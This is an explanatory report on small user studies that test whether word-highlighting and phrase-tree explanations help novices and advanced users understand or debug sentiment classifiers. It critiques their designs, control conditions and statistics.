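# Pilot user studies of visual explanations for sentiment classifiers, with novice and advanced users

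## Sentiment classifiers, visual explanations and the two groups of users

A sentiment classifier is a model that labels a text as positive or negative, sometimes with finer grades such as one to five stars. Companies use these models on product reviews, survey answers and social media posts when there are too many for people to read. The model turns a text into a number, usually the probability that the text is positive, and the label depends on whether that number is above one half. It learns how words relate to labels from examples that people have already labelled. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained a separate classifier for each of five categories of Amazon products, using 200,000 reviews per category and counting one-star reviews as negative and five-star reviews as positive. Their models were simple and gave each word a fixed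 weight. BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018, represents each word based on the words around it, and today's large language models can label a review when simply instructed to.

A sentiment classifier outputs a probability but no reasons for it. Visual explanations are meant to supply reasons, usually by colouring the words that influenced the prediction. Their designers claim that these displays will help novices understand the model and give advanced users hints for improving it. Researchers have tested both claims in user studies, many of them small.

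### One phrase, three displays

A hypothetical classifier gives the phrase "not very good" a 0.20 probability of being positive, and so labels it negative. A simple way to find out which words mattered is to delete each one in turn and see how the output changes.

| Word deleted | Text left over | Probability of positive | Score of the deleted word |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | not very good | 0.20 | |
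| not | very good | 0.95 | −0.75 |
| very | not good | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| good | not very | 0.05 | +0.15 |

The last column is a feature attribution, a score for how much each word pushed the classifier towards or away from its answer. Here the score is the probability with the word minus the probability without it. "Not" lowers the probability by 75 percentage points. "Very" raises it slightly, since "not very good" is milder than "not good".

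A heat map of "not very good" shows "not" on deep red and the other two words on pale green. A bar chart shows one long bar to the left for "not" and two short ones to the right, so the reader can see that "good" counts for slightly more than "very", a difference that is hard to see between two pale greens. A counterfactual explanation replaces the scores with slightly changed versions of the text to show which edits change the classifier's answer. For example, "very good" is classified as positive, while "not good" is still classified as negative.

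Both the heat map and the bar chart give each word a single score, so the reader has to work out that "not" reverses "good". Some researchers have built explanations from pairs of words to deal with negation, but as Qu and colleagues point out, sentiment often depends on longer patterns.

The crudest way to score words is to delete them one at a time. LIME, a widely used refinement, repeatedly deletes random words and fits a weighted sum to the classifier's answers; the weights then serve as scores. It needs only those answers, so it works even when the model's internals are inaccessible. Other methods trace the output back through the network to calculate how fast it would change if the numbers that represent a word shifted slightly. *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, lists three of these beside LIME. Grad L2 Norm keeps only the size of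 that rate of change, so its heat map can show that a word mattered but not in which direction. Grad · Input recovers a direction by multiplying the rate by the word's own numbers. Integrated Gradients adds up the rates along a path from a blank text to the real one. The methods can disagree about the same sentence, and the tutorial says that "salience methods are imperfect". Any user study of a heat map therefore also tests the scoring method behind it, and a poor result could come from either the heat map or the method.

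### The Language Interpretability Tool

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) introduced a tool that lets users search a set of texts, see the classifier's accuracy on any subset, open a heat map for one sentence, and edit that sentence to see how the answer changes, all on one browser page. Google's PAIR team still maintains the tool, now called the Learning Interpretability Tool. According to its project page, *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, it now handles images and tables as well as text and includes examples for generative models, but the quick-start demo still opens on a small BERT model that classifies sentences from movie reviews.

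PAIR's tutorial *Exploring a Sentiment Classifier* examines whether a model handles negation. A search for "not" returns 67 sentences, and the model classifies 91% of them correctly, slightly above its accuracy on the whole set. In one of these sentences, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie," the heat map marks "not" and "ultimate" as important. Deleting "not" by hand makes the prediction strongly positive, and the tutorial concludes that the model handles negation correctly. Tenney and colleagues had used the same example with an earlier model, which classified all 56 of its "not" sentences correctly. They also replaced "ultimate" with "worst", and the prediction became mildly positive.

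This method is sensible, because a developer can form a guess from the heat map and test it with an edit, but it provides only weak support for the conclusion. An accuracy of 91% means that about six of the 67 sentences were misclassified, and the tutorial examines none of them, though a developer would look there for something to fix. Only members of the team that built the tool read the heat map, and neither account includes a test of whether other people would read it the same way or find it useful.

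### Two claims and how to measure them

The natural test of whether a novice understands the model is to show them new texts and ask them to predict the classifier's answer, even if that answer is wrong. This skill is known as simulatability. Someone who has grasped what "not" does in the invented classifier should expect it to label "not bad" as positive. Block and Ragan, in *Micro-entries*, a review of ways to find out what users believe about a system, treat correct prediction as a concrete sign of understanding. They add that people can predict correctly without knowing why, and suggest also asking for confidence ratings and explanations in the user's own words.

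The claim about advanced users needs a different test. The explanations are supposed to give them hints, which are specific statements about a fault in the classifier or a change that would improve it, such as "it loses track of 'not' when several words come before the adjective, so add training sentences like that". To check a hint, researchers can make the change and count errors on fresh texts, or they can put a defect into the classifier beforehand and see who finds it. Users' scores at predicting the classifier's answers can't replace these tests, because a novice might foresee every mistake and not know how to fix one, while an engineer might trace a batch of mislabelled training data from a single odd heat map and still be mediocre at predicting the next answer.

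Many studies run neither test and just ask people whether they liked the explanation or trust the system. These questions are quick to ask, and the answers matter if the worry is that people will refuse to use the system, but they are a bad guide to understanding. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming a US Social Security pension. A third got no explanations, a third got "placebic" ones that sound like reasons but add nothing (the stated age "produces the most benefits"), and a third got useful ones (this person will live long, so should file later for larger monthly payments). On a test without help, people who had seen useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, against 3.05 for those who had seen placebic ones, yet both groups were equally satisfied with the software agent that gave the explanations.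 The advantage over no explanations was less clear, reaching statistical significance for the bonus payments participants earned but not for the size of their errors.

People can trust one type of explanation more even when it is worse at helping them catch an AI's errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants judged whether fat made up more than a given share of a plate of food. A simulated AI gave them advice and justified it by either listing ingredients or showing photographs of similar plates. When the advice was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the ingredient lists, yet 65% of them said they trusted the ingredient version more.

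Qu and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers using words whose effect surprises people, such as "problems", which predicts a positive review because satisfied buyers write "no more problems". Without a tool, participants guessed the direction of the effect correctly half the time, no better than chance. A pie chart of the positive and negative reviews containing the word made participants significantly more accurate, but they did not rate the system as any more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Those ratings may have been justified, because the chart nearly gives the answer away, and participants who saw only the chart had trouble naming situations in which a reviewer would use the word that way. Correct answers given while the chart is visible may therefore show only that participants can read it.

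### Who counts as a novice

In this report, a novice is a participant with no training in machine learning, whatever their other expertise. An advanced user has built or debugged text classifiers and could change the one under study. The ability to change the classifier matters as much as the experience, because a hint from someone who cannot change the model, or does not know what can be changed in it, tends to go no further than a complaint. A student who has taken one machine learning course but has never built or debugged a classifier belongs to neither group.

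Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, argue against treating novice and advanced users as ends of one scale. They sort knowledge into formal (theory), instrumental (skill with tools) and personal (lived experience), and ask whether each kind concerns machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the wider social setting. A person can have a lot of knowledge in one of these combinations and none in another. Suresh and colleagues also object to reserving debugging for developers, since people who know a setting from the inside are often better placed to notice a model's mistakes. For example, a bookseller who knows nothing about neural networks could tell an engineer that "predictable" is an insult in a review of a thriller but may be praise in a review of a printer.

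Experiments support at least part of this. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 people explanations of an image classifier's decisions about handwritten digits. People's response times, and how correct and helpful they found the system, differed markedly between familiar numerals and numerals from the Kannada script of southern India. Reading charts is a separate skill. The developers of *Visus* (2019), a system for building models without programming, tested it with subject specialists who knew little data science, including a biologist with a doctorate. These users struggled with a visual summary of a classifier's rules until an expert explained it to them. Sentiment narrows the gap in subject knowledge because most adults can judge a product review in their own language, which is partly why Qu and colleagues chose it. It doesn't help users read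 charts.

Advanced users may mistake familiarity with machine learning for insight. In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) studied people trying out prototype systems for building models. They report that participants more familiar with machine learning felt better supported and more able to discover things in the data, but this did not necessarily lead to meaningful insights. The main analysis included only 38 people, so the finding is little more than a reason for caution.

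### Compared with what?

These measures mean little without a control condition, in which participants see either no explanation or a random one. In Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment, people working alone got 46% of the plates right, people who saw the AI's advice without explanations got 68%, and people who saw the advice with explanations got 74%. Without the advice-only group, the researchers might have credited the explanations with the whole gain, when most of it came from the advice.

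The choice of control condition is open to dispute. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, a report on an earlier experiment with chess puzzles, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that people will be more satisfied with almost any explanation than with none, so the fair comparison is with an empty explanation. In their own pension experiment, however, people who got empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who got none. The proposal still has merit, because it separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one at all. It is hard to apply to heat maps, though, since colouring words at random produces a misleading explanation rather than an empty one, a distinction Shymanski and colleagues also make.

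Researchers also have to decide whether each participant sees one condition or all of them. In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one. Qu and colleagues, for example, put 50 people in each of six groups, one of which had no tool. Such studies need many participants because people vary a good deal. A within-subjects design shows every person every condition and compares each person's results across conditions. This takes fewer people, but what they learn in one condition can affect their results in the next. A participant who has discovered that a classifier often misclassifies sentences containing "not" will still know this when the heat map is removed. Balancing the order of conditions helps. In the food experiment, everyone in the group with explanations saw both kinds, in an order that varied from person to person. Gleaves and colleagues went further. They planned for each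 participant to test two systems but analysed only the results from the first.

Advanced users are scarce, so studies of them tend to be small, and researchers often call these studies pilots. The word has a narrower meaning in medical research. Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials*, define a pilot study as a future study, or part of one, run on a smaller scale to find out whether it can be done, whether to go ahead, and how. Bond, Lancaster and colleagues (2023), in *Pilot and feasibility studies*, recalled that many papers had seemed to carry the label because of limitations such as a small sample, and not because a larger study was to follow. By this definition, a study in which eight engineers say that a heat map helped them is not a pilot just because it is small. A pilot with the same eight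 engineers would report whether they finished the task in the time allowed and whether the test was so easy that everyone got full marks. A pilot can also lead researchers to abandon the main study. One that Bond and colleagues describe, on preventing falls among older people, showed that the planned intervention was unlikely to have an effect, and the main trial never went ahead.

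## Eleven graduate students choosing the more accurate sentiment model

In 2018 Chandan Singh, James Murdoch and Bin Yu of the University of California, Berkeley, showed eleven graduate students explanations of two sentiment classifiers and asked them to pick the more accurate classifier. The experiment was one of several tests in a paper, finalized in 2019, about a display that shows how words combine. With a heat map, readers have to work out those combinations themselves.

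### A tree of phrases

The display is a tree that joins neighbouring words into longer and longer phrases until it reaches the whole sentence. Each word is coloured blue for positive, red for negative or white for neutral, and each phrase has its own score and colour. In the paper's example, "not very good", "very" joins "good" to make a strongly positive phrase, and adding "not" makes the whole phrase negative.

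*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) describes how contextual decomposition (CD) scores any group of words, and how agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) uses those scores to build the tree. At each layer of the network, CD splits the result into a part that comes from the chosen words and a part that comes from everything else. The two parts always add up to the network's real result, and the chosen words' part of the final output is their score. ACD compares the score of a joined phrase with the sum of the scores of its parts, and first joins the words for which the phrase's score exceeds that sum by the most.

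Suppose CD scores "not" at −0.3, "very" at +0.1 and "good" at +0.8 (these numbers are invented).

| Phrase | Score of the phrase | Sum of its parts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| not very | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| very good | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| not very good | −1.2 | +1.1 | −2.3 |

ACD first joins "very" and "good" because the phrase scores higher than the two words do separately. It then adds "not". If scores simply added up, "not very good" would score +1.1, but the network gives it −1.2, a drop of 2.3 due to the negation.

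### The task

The better model was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The researchers trained it on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and it classified 86% of test sentences correctly. They made the worse model by replacing 25% of the weights in a copy with random values, which lowered its accuracy to about 80%.

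Each question showed two sentences, with an explanation from each model for each sentence, and the student wrote down A or B. All four explanations came from the same method, which was ACD, CD without the tree, Integrated Gradients or occlusion. Occlusion blanks out part of the text and measures the change in the model's output. Every student answered three questions per method, making twelve about sentiment. They answered twelve more for a model that reads handwritten digits and another twelve for one that labels photographs. The order of the 36 comparisons was randomized for each student.

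One strength of this design is that the question has a right answer, so a display can't do well just by being attractive. Students can tell whether a model labelled a short review correctly, so they might simply pick the model that got the sentence right. To prevent this, the researchers included two sentences in each question, one that only model A labelled correctly and one that only model B did. *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text* (2019) describes an earlier version of the task, with images, that prevented the same shortcut by showing only cases that both models got right. The Berkeley rule seems better to me in one respect that matters for debugging, because participants see mistakes as well as successes.

 

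The experiment had no condition without explanations, so the baseline is the 50% expected from guessing. Comparing against that baseline probably overstates the benefit of the explanations slightly, because a student who saw only the labels might choose correctly after noticing that one model had failed on an easy sentence and the other on a hard one.

A bigger difficulty is that the worse model was made with random weights, which damage a network all over, whereas the faults developers have to find usually come from something the network learned. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, used a more realistic pair of text classifiers. One had learned from features of its training data that did not carry over to other texts, and the researchers had removed many of those features from the other's training data. The flawed classifier scored higher on the ordinary test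 set, at 94.0% against 88.6%, but lower on a fresh collection of texts about religion, at 57.3% against 69.0%. Explanations are useful in that case because ordinary test accuracy favors the wrong model, whereas in the Berkeley experiment test accuracy already identified the better one.

### What the students got right

On sentiment, the students chose the better model most often with ACD, and they did better than guessing only with ACD and CD. ACD's lead over Integrated Gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over CD was not. ACD uses the same scoring method as CD and adds the tree, which was the new idea. The sentiment results therefore give some support to the scores but very little to the tree.

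ACD did about as well as the other methods with handwritten digits. With photographs it was the only method to beat guessing, but the p-values for its lead over the others were between 0.07 and 0.15, which the original paper called only suggestive. In their 2021 account, Singh and colleagues write that ACD "substantially outperforms" the earlier methods on photographs but omit the p-values.

### How much 33 answers can show

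Each of the eleven students answered three questions about sentiment for each method, giving 33 answers per method. Suppose 70% of them were correct. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 33), or 0.080. A 95% confidence interval would extend 1.96 standard errors, or about 16 percentage points, in each direction, from 54% to 86%.

This textbook formula is unreliable for so few answers. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), it performed poorly in small samples, while an alternative, the Wilson interval, performed well. The Wilson interval here runs from 53% to 83%, which is still above guessing.

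The answers were not independent, however. A student who is good at reading these displays will tend to get all three questions right, so a third answer from the same student adds less information than an answer from a new one. The standard correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers in each cluster (here, each student) and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same cluster. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values of ρ lie between 0 and 0.20, though the range is very wide. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1.4, so the 33 answers provide as much information as about 24 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of √1.4, to about 19 points. With 24 answers, the Wilson interval for a score of 70% starts just below 50%, so that score would no longer be clearly better than guessing.

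Clustering can have a much larger effect than this. Language model tests often include several questions about the same passage, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports standard errors that more than tripled once the calculation accounted for this clustering.

The significance tests are harder to judge. They were one-sided, which makes it easier to reach significance in the expected direction. They also treated the answers for two methods as coming from separate groups, although the same students had answered about the same sentences. This can hide a real difference, because comparing each student's answers for the two methods removes some of the noise. These errors have opposite effects, and only the individual answers would show which effect was larger.

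### Three sets of sentences

The 33 answers were also clustered by text, since all eleven students saw the same three pairs of sentences. If one pair made the better model obvious, all eleven answers to it were more likely to be correct. Each answer shares its student with two others and its sentences with ten others. If both correlations are 0.2, the design effect is 1 + (2 × 0.2) + (10 × 0.2), or 3.4. The same calculation gives the margins for other designs, again assuming 70% of answers are correct.

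| Design | Answers | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 11 students, the same 3 pairs | 33 | ±29 |
| 100 students, the same 3 pairs | 300 | ±24 |
| 11 students, the same 30 pairs | 330 | ±15 |
| 11 students, 3 different pairs each | 33 | ±19 |

Adding students hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number of them, the margin would stay at about 23 points, because the study would measure precisely how people do on three pairs of sentences but provide little information about how they do on others. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that when all participants respond to the same sample of items, adding participants raises the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a limit, which may be low.

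Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found the same problem in brain-imaging studies. In their simulations with moderate differences between items, accounting for those differences shrank the standardised effect by 17% on average with 16 participants and 64 items, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 items. They recommend using many items, or giving different items to different people.

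The Berkeley researchers reused the sentences, showing the same three pairs with all four methods, so that no method could win by drawing easier pairs. This makes the comparison between methods fairer than the margins in the table suggest, but it doesn't correct for a method that suits certain sentences. A tree should do well on a sentence whose sentiment depends on the word "not", and with only three pairs, one or two such sentences could decide the result. Giving each student a different three pairs, and showing those pairs with all four methods, would have kept the comparison fair and covered 33 pairs with the same number of answers.

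The choice of sentences further limits how widely the result applies. The researchers took sentences of five to twenty words on which the two models disagreed most. Each question had to include one sentence that only A got right and one that only B got right, so students saw the better model make mistakes on half of its sentences, compared with about one in seven normally. Picking at random among all the sentences on which the models disagreed would have given a fairer sample.

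Other studies show that a small group can get through far more than the Berkeley study's three sets of examples. For *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation* (2019), seven graduate students judged explanations of 100 randomly chosen film-review sentences. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), twelve people ranked 120 explanations of 40 factual claims. Neither task had a right answer in the way the Berkeley one did.

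### Who took part

All eleven students had taken a machine learning class, so none was a novice, but that alone did not make them advanced users. Nobody asked them what was wrong with the worse model or how to fix it. The experiment therefore tested neither of the two claims made for visual explanations. Singh and colleagues argue that interpretability is poorly specified without a particular audience and problem, yet they describe the participants only as "subjects" and conclude that ACD helps "users". A later study used the same task with crowd workers.

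### Ranking displays by trust

In a separate part of the survey, the students ranked all four methods by how much each one's explanation of the same prediction made them trust the model. They did this for three examples in each of the three datasets. On sentiment, ACD ranked significantly above every other method, including CD, with p-values below 0.005. So students clearly trusted the model more when CD's scores were shown in a tree, though the tree had not clearly helped them find the better model.

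The ranking could not show whether that trust was deserved. The instructions told the students that they were now seeing only "the good model", and every prediction they saw was correct. A display that makes any prediction look reasonable would rank well under those conditions. But it would do harm in practice, because a person checking a classifier needs to trust it less when it is wrong. The researchers could have tested for this by asking for the same rankings on the scrambled model's mistakes, where a high rank would have counted against a display.

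Training in machine learning does little to prevent misplaced confidence. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment with 119 people who work with machine learning. Those with access to interpretability tools were 17% less accurate about the data and the model than those without, and spent about a fifth as much time on the task.

Other researchers reused the trust ranking in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019), where people ranked four displays for a BERT sentiment classifier. ACD, which the Berkeley students had trusted most, ranked significantly below a newer method called SOC. The paper also compared each method's phrase scores with people's own ratings of the same phrases. For an LSTM, ACD had the lowest correlation of the eight methods, at 0.19, while occlusion reached 0.49. Agreement with people is an imperfect check,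 because a classifier may treat a phrase differently from the way a person would.

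## Crowd workers judging nine explanation methods on Amazon reviews

The Berkeley experiment used three pairs of sentences and had no control condition. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) used 100 texts per task and compared seven explanation methods with two that picked words at random. For Amazon reviews, they recruited 367 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They also ran the tasks on scientific abstracts, with 121 graduates and postgraduate students.

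### The classifier and its explanations

The sentiment classifier was a convolutional neural network, which detects informative sequences of two, three or four neighbouring words. The researchers trained it on 100,000 reviews, and it reached an F1 score of 0.90 on new ones. F1 combines the share of the classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of positive reviews that it finds. The classifier's accuracy was also 0.90.

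Each method listed the pieces of a review that counted most towards the classifier's label (evidence) and most against it (counter-evidence). LIME picked single words. LRP and DeepLIFT pass the network's output back through its layers and give each word a share of it. The researchers ran two versions of each, one that picked single words and one that picked short runs of words. They also designed two methods for this type of network. Grad-CAM-Text favours runs of words that the network responded to strongly and that had a large effect on the label. The other method trains a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the network's final layers, and lists the runs of words that the tree used. The random methods picked either single words or runs of words.

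### Three tasks

In the model-choice task, workers saw a whole review, the label two classifiers had both given it, and each classifier's top three pieces of evidence highlighted in the text. They had to say which classifier was more reasonable. The weaker classifier had the same design but was trained for one pass through the data instead of eight, and its F1 score was 0.81. In an invented example, both classifiers label "The kettle leaked within a week and nobody answered my emails" as negative. The highlighted words are "leaked", "week" and "nobody" for one classifier and "kettle", "and" and "my" for the other.

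In the fragment task, workers saw three pieces of evidence from a review, but not the full review, and guessed whether it was positive or negative. For example, in one of the paper's sample explanations, for a review of a hip-hop CD, Grad-CAM-Text's top three fragments are "n't even on the", "not what I was" and "hits Volume 3 :". Most people would guess negative. The classifier also labelled it negative, although the review's label in the data is positive. A guess of negative would still count in the method's favour, because the aim was to guess the classifier's label. The classifier had labelled every review in this task with more than 90% confidence.

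The uncertain-review task used reviews on which the classifier's confidence was below 70%. Workers guessed each review's true label from the classifier's label and probabilities, three pieces of evidence and three of counter-evidence, again without seeing the review. The classifier gave one review, of kitchen tongs, a 0.514 probability of being positive. LIME's evidence was "comfortably", "wanted" and "helps", and its counter-evidence was "not", "else" and "someone". The strongest evidence for positive, "comfortably", came from a complaint that the handles "didn't fit comfortably".

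A method scored +1 for a right answer if the worker was confident and +0.5 if not, and −1 or −0.5 for a wrong one. Workers could also state no preference, for a score of zero, except in the uncertain-review task. In each task, the classifier, or both classifiers, had labelled half of the 100 texts correctly and half incorrectly. Nine methods and 100 texts made 900 questions per task. Three workers answered each question, giving 8,100 answers over the three tasks, or about 22 per person.

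These are the average scores on Amazon reviews:

| Explanation | Model choice | Fragments | Uncertain reviews, classifier right | Uncertain reviews, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.53 | −0.43 |
| Random runs of words | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.54 | −0.55 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.69 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.50 | −0.54 |
| LRP, runs | −0.07 | 0.26 | 0.60 | −0.43 |
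| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 | −0.53 |
| DeepLIFT, runs | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.59 | −0.49 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.51 | −0.42 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | 0.64 | 0.60 | −0.40 |

### Nobody could spot the weaker model

Grad-CAM-Text had the best score in the model-choice task, 0.07. If every answer had been confident, that score would mean 53 or 54 right answers in every 100. It was not significantly better than the score of any other method, including the random ones.

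With 300 answers per method, the study was large enough to detect a strong effect. If the answers are independent and a typical one lies 0.75 from zero, midway between an unsure answer and a confident one, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.75 / √300, or about 0.085. If people always answered confidently and chose the better model 60% of the time, a method would have scored 0.20, well above that margin. The study could have missed a much smaller benefit.

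The workers also hardly agreed with one another. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often pairs of people give the same answer with how often they would do so by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs that agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In the model-choice task, kappa was 0.054 when people's confidence was ignored. If workers chose each classifier 45% of the time and had no preference in the remaining 10%, two people would agree 41.5% of the time by chance, and just under 45% of the time with a kappa of 0.054.

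An average near zero can mean that people are guessing, or that the explanations lead nearly everyone to the right answer on some texts and nearly everyone to the wrong answer on others. Kappa helps distinguish these cases because it would be high in the second. The model-choice result looks like guessing.

The uncertain-review task shows the other pattern. Its averages over all texts were also close to zero, from −0.03 to 0.10, but kappa was 0.499. If workers chose positive half the time, 75% of pairs agreed, and all three workers gave the same answer on about 62% of questions, compared with 25% by chance. Kappa fell to 0.212 when confident and unsure answers were counted as different. Kappa tends to be lower when there are more categories, so the usual cut-offs for "fair" or "moderate" agreement are a poor guide. The paper gives only one kappa per task for all nine methods together, so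 it is unclear whether workers agreed more about LIME's explanations than about random words.

The look of the explanations seems to have influenced some answers in the model-choice task. When two explanations seemed about equally sensible, people preferred the one with more fragments. This probably hurt the decision trees, because the better classifier's tree tended to list fewer fragments, relying on a few highly relevant ones. Participants also said they sometimes marked down oddly placed highlights, such as one spanning the end of one sentence and the start of the next. Methods that pick runs of a fixed length often produce these. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend respecting sentence structure when choosing what to highlight, though people may also want reasons for the highlights. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review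 detection, one participant asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

### Convincing evidence for wrong answers

LIME scored 0.69 in the fragment task, against 0.06 for random words. People could usually guess the classifier's label from three words, and whether the label was correct made little difference. LIME scored 0.74 on correctly labelled reviews and 0.64 on mislabelled ones.

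This explains how LIME could do so well here yet score −0.02 in the model-choice task. When a classifier is reasonably accurate, the words LIME picks tend to suit the label. The weaker classifier, with an F1 score of 0.81, must have learned most of the words that obviously signal a label. When both classifiers call a review negative, LIME can find negative-sounding words for each, so both look reasonable. The weaker classifier's faults should be easiest to see in the reviews that only it got wrong, but the task excluded these so that workers could not simply pick the classifier with the correct label. The Berkeley study had prevented this without excluding such texts.

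Evidence that justifies a label is therefore different from evidence that reveals a fault. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni argue that convincing evidence for a wrong label can still help people see a classifier's weakness and write new training examples to correct it. In *Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration*, Lertvittayakumjorn later built a framework for people to debug classifiers in this way. But they must first know that the label is wrong, which they can't learn from three convincing words.

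LIME's score on mistakes may also overstate how badly people were misled. The reviewer of the hip-hop CD complains that the listed songs are missing and that the other songs, though good, were not what they wanted. Most readers would probably call this review negative, whatever its official label. Such reviews are likely to be common among the classifier's confident mistakes, and the fragments represent their text fairly.

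LRP and DeepLIFT, by contrast, scored much lower when the classifier was wrong. With runs of words, LRP scored 0.45 when the classifier was right and 0.08 when it was wrong, and DeepLIFT scored 0.47 and −0.01. This counts against them in the fragment task, but it could be useful in practice, since unconvincing evidence might alert a reader to a mistake. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that it helped LRP in the uncertain-review task, because the counter-evidence could draw people's attention to the true label. There is little sign of this in the Amazon results for that task, where LRP with runs of words scored −0.43 when the classifier was wrong, the same as random words.

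### An earlier guessing study on film reviews

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) had already asked 445 crowd workers to guess a sentiment classifier's output. The workers saw film reviews with 10 or 20 words highlighted, after a quiz had taught them that the classifier could be wrong. They guessed correctly 52% of the time with random highlights, 80% or 85% with LIME, depending on how many samples it used, and 87% with a method that deletes one word at a time.

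The hardest reviews are those the classifier got wrong, because a worker who just judges the review will guess wrong. On positive reviews that the classifier had called negative, workers were right 36% of the time when ten random words were highlighted and 78% of the time when the ten words were chosen by deletion. Nguyen also took ten words chosen by a gradient method and replaced two, four, six or eight of them with random ones. Accuracy on the same group of reviews fell from 73% with none replaced to 52% with eight replaced. This steady decline is stronger evidence that workers were using the particular words highlighted than a single comparison would be.

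Workers did badly on some explanations that a developer would find useful. In one case, the classifier wrongly classified a review as positive, and the highlighted words included "quentin" and "clint", which it had learned to associate with praise from its training reviews. Most workers guessed wrong. An advanced user might recognise the film-makers' names and conclude that the classifier was relying on who made a film, but the explanation still scores low on a guessing task.

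### Random explanations as a control

In the uncertain-review task, LIME scored about the same as random words. On reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, LIME scored 0.50 and random words scored 0.53. When the classifier was wrong, they scored −0.45 and −0.43. People were mostly following the label and probabilities on the screen. Someone who always did so without confidence would score exactly 0.5 when the classifier was right and −0.5 when it was wrong. The paper concludes that LRP with runs of words works "fairly well" for uncertain predictions, but on Amazon reviews it averaged 0.08 against 0.05 for random words. The evidence for it comes from the scientific abstracts, where it scored 0.17 and neither random method exceeded 0.02.

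Random fragments contain some information, particularly when people can't see the text they came from. In the fragment task, random runs of words scored 0.12, twice as much as random single words. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, measured how much information random words carry, using classifiers that detect offensive tweets. They cut tweets of about 14 words down to four random words and ran the classifiers again. The most accurate classifier gave the same label it had given the full tweet 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

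Their user study had 286 valid participants and compared faithful highlights, random highlights and no highlights. With a 76% accurate classifier, average trust was 2.6 with faithful highlights, 2.2 with random ones and 2.6 with none. Without the no-highlight condition, the researchers might have concluded that faithful highlights increase trust, when random highlights reduce it.

Comparing explanations only with no explanation can also mislead. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed data from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Heat maps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no explanation, but random heat maps raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap. Without the random heat maps, researchers would have credited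 the whole improvement to the choice of words. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more closely. A study therefore needs both a random control and a no-explanation control, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had only the random one. In the uncertain-review task, a group that saw the label and probabilities without any fragments would have shown directly how much people were just following the classifier.

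That task also withheld the review itself, which people would normally have. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who has the text and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Real people gain only if the explanation helps them notice something they would have missed, and most people can judge a product review without help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the sentiment part of that study and found that explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points compared with showing the AI's prediction and confidence alone.

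### Graduates reading scientific abstracts

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used abstracts of scientific papers on arXiv for the other half of their experiment. The classifier sorted them into computer science, mathematics and physics. The participants, graduates who had studied these subjects or engineering, had some success in the model-choice task. When both classifiers were right, LRP and DeepLIFT with runs of words scored 0.24 and 0.22, while both random methods scored below zero. When both classifiers were wrong, no method was clearly best.

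Subject knowledge clearly helped with some questions. The classifier had labelled one computer science abstract as physics, giving computer science a probability of only 0.07. LRP's evidence for physics included the machine learning phrases "derive policy gradients" and "armed bandit settings with", and the participant confidently chose computer science. A reader who did not know these terms would have had little reason to overrule the classifier.

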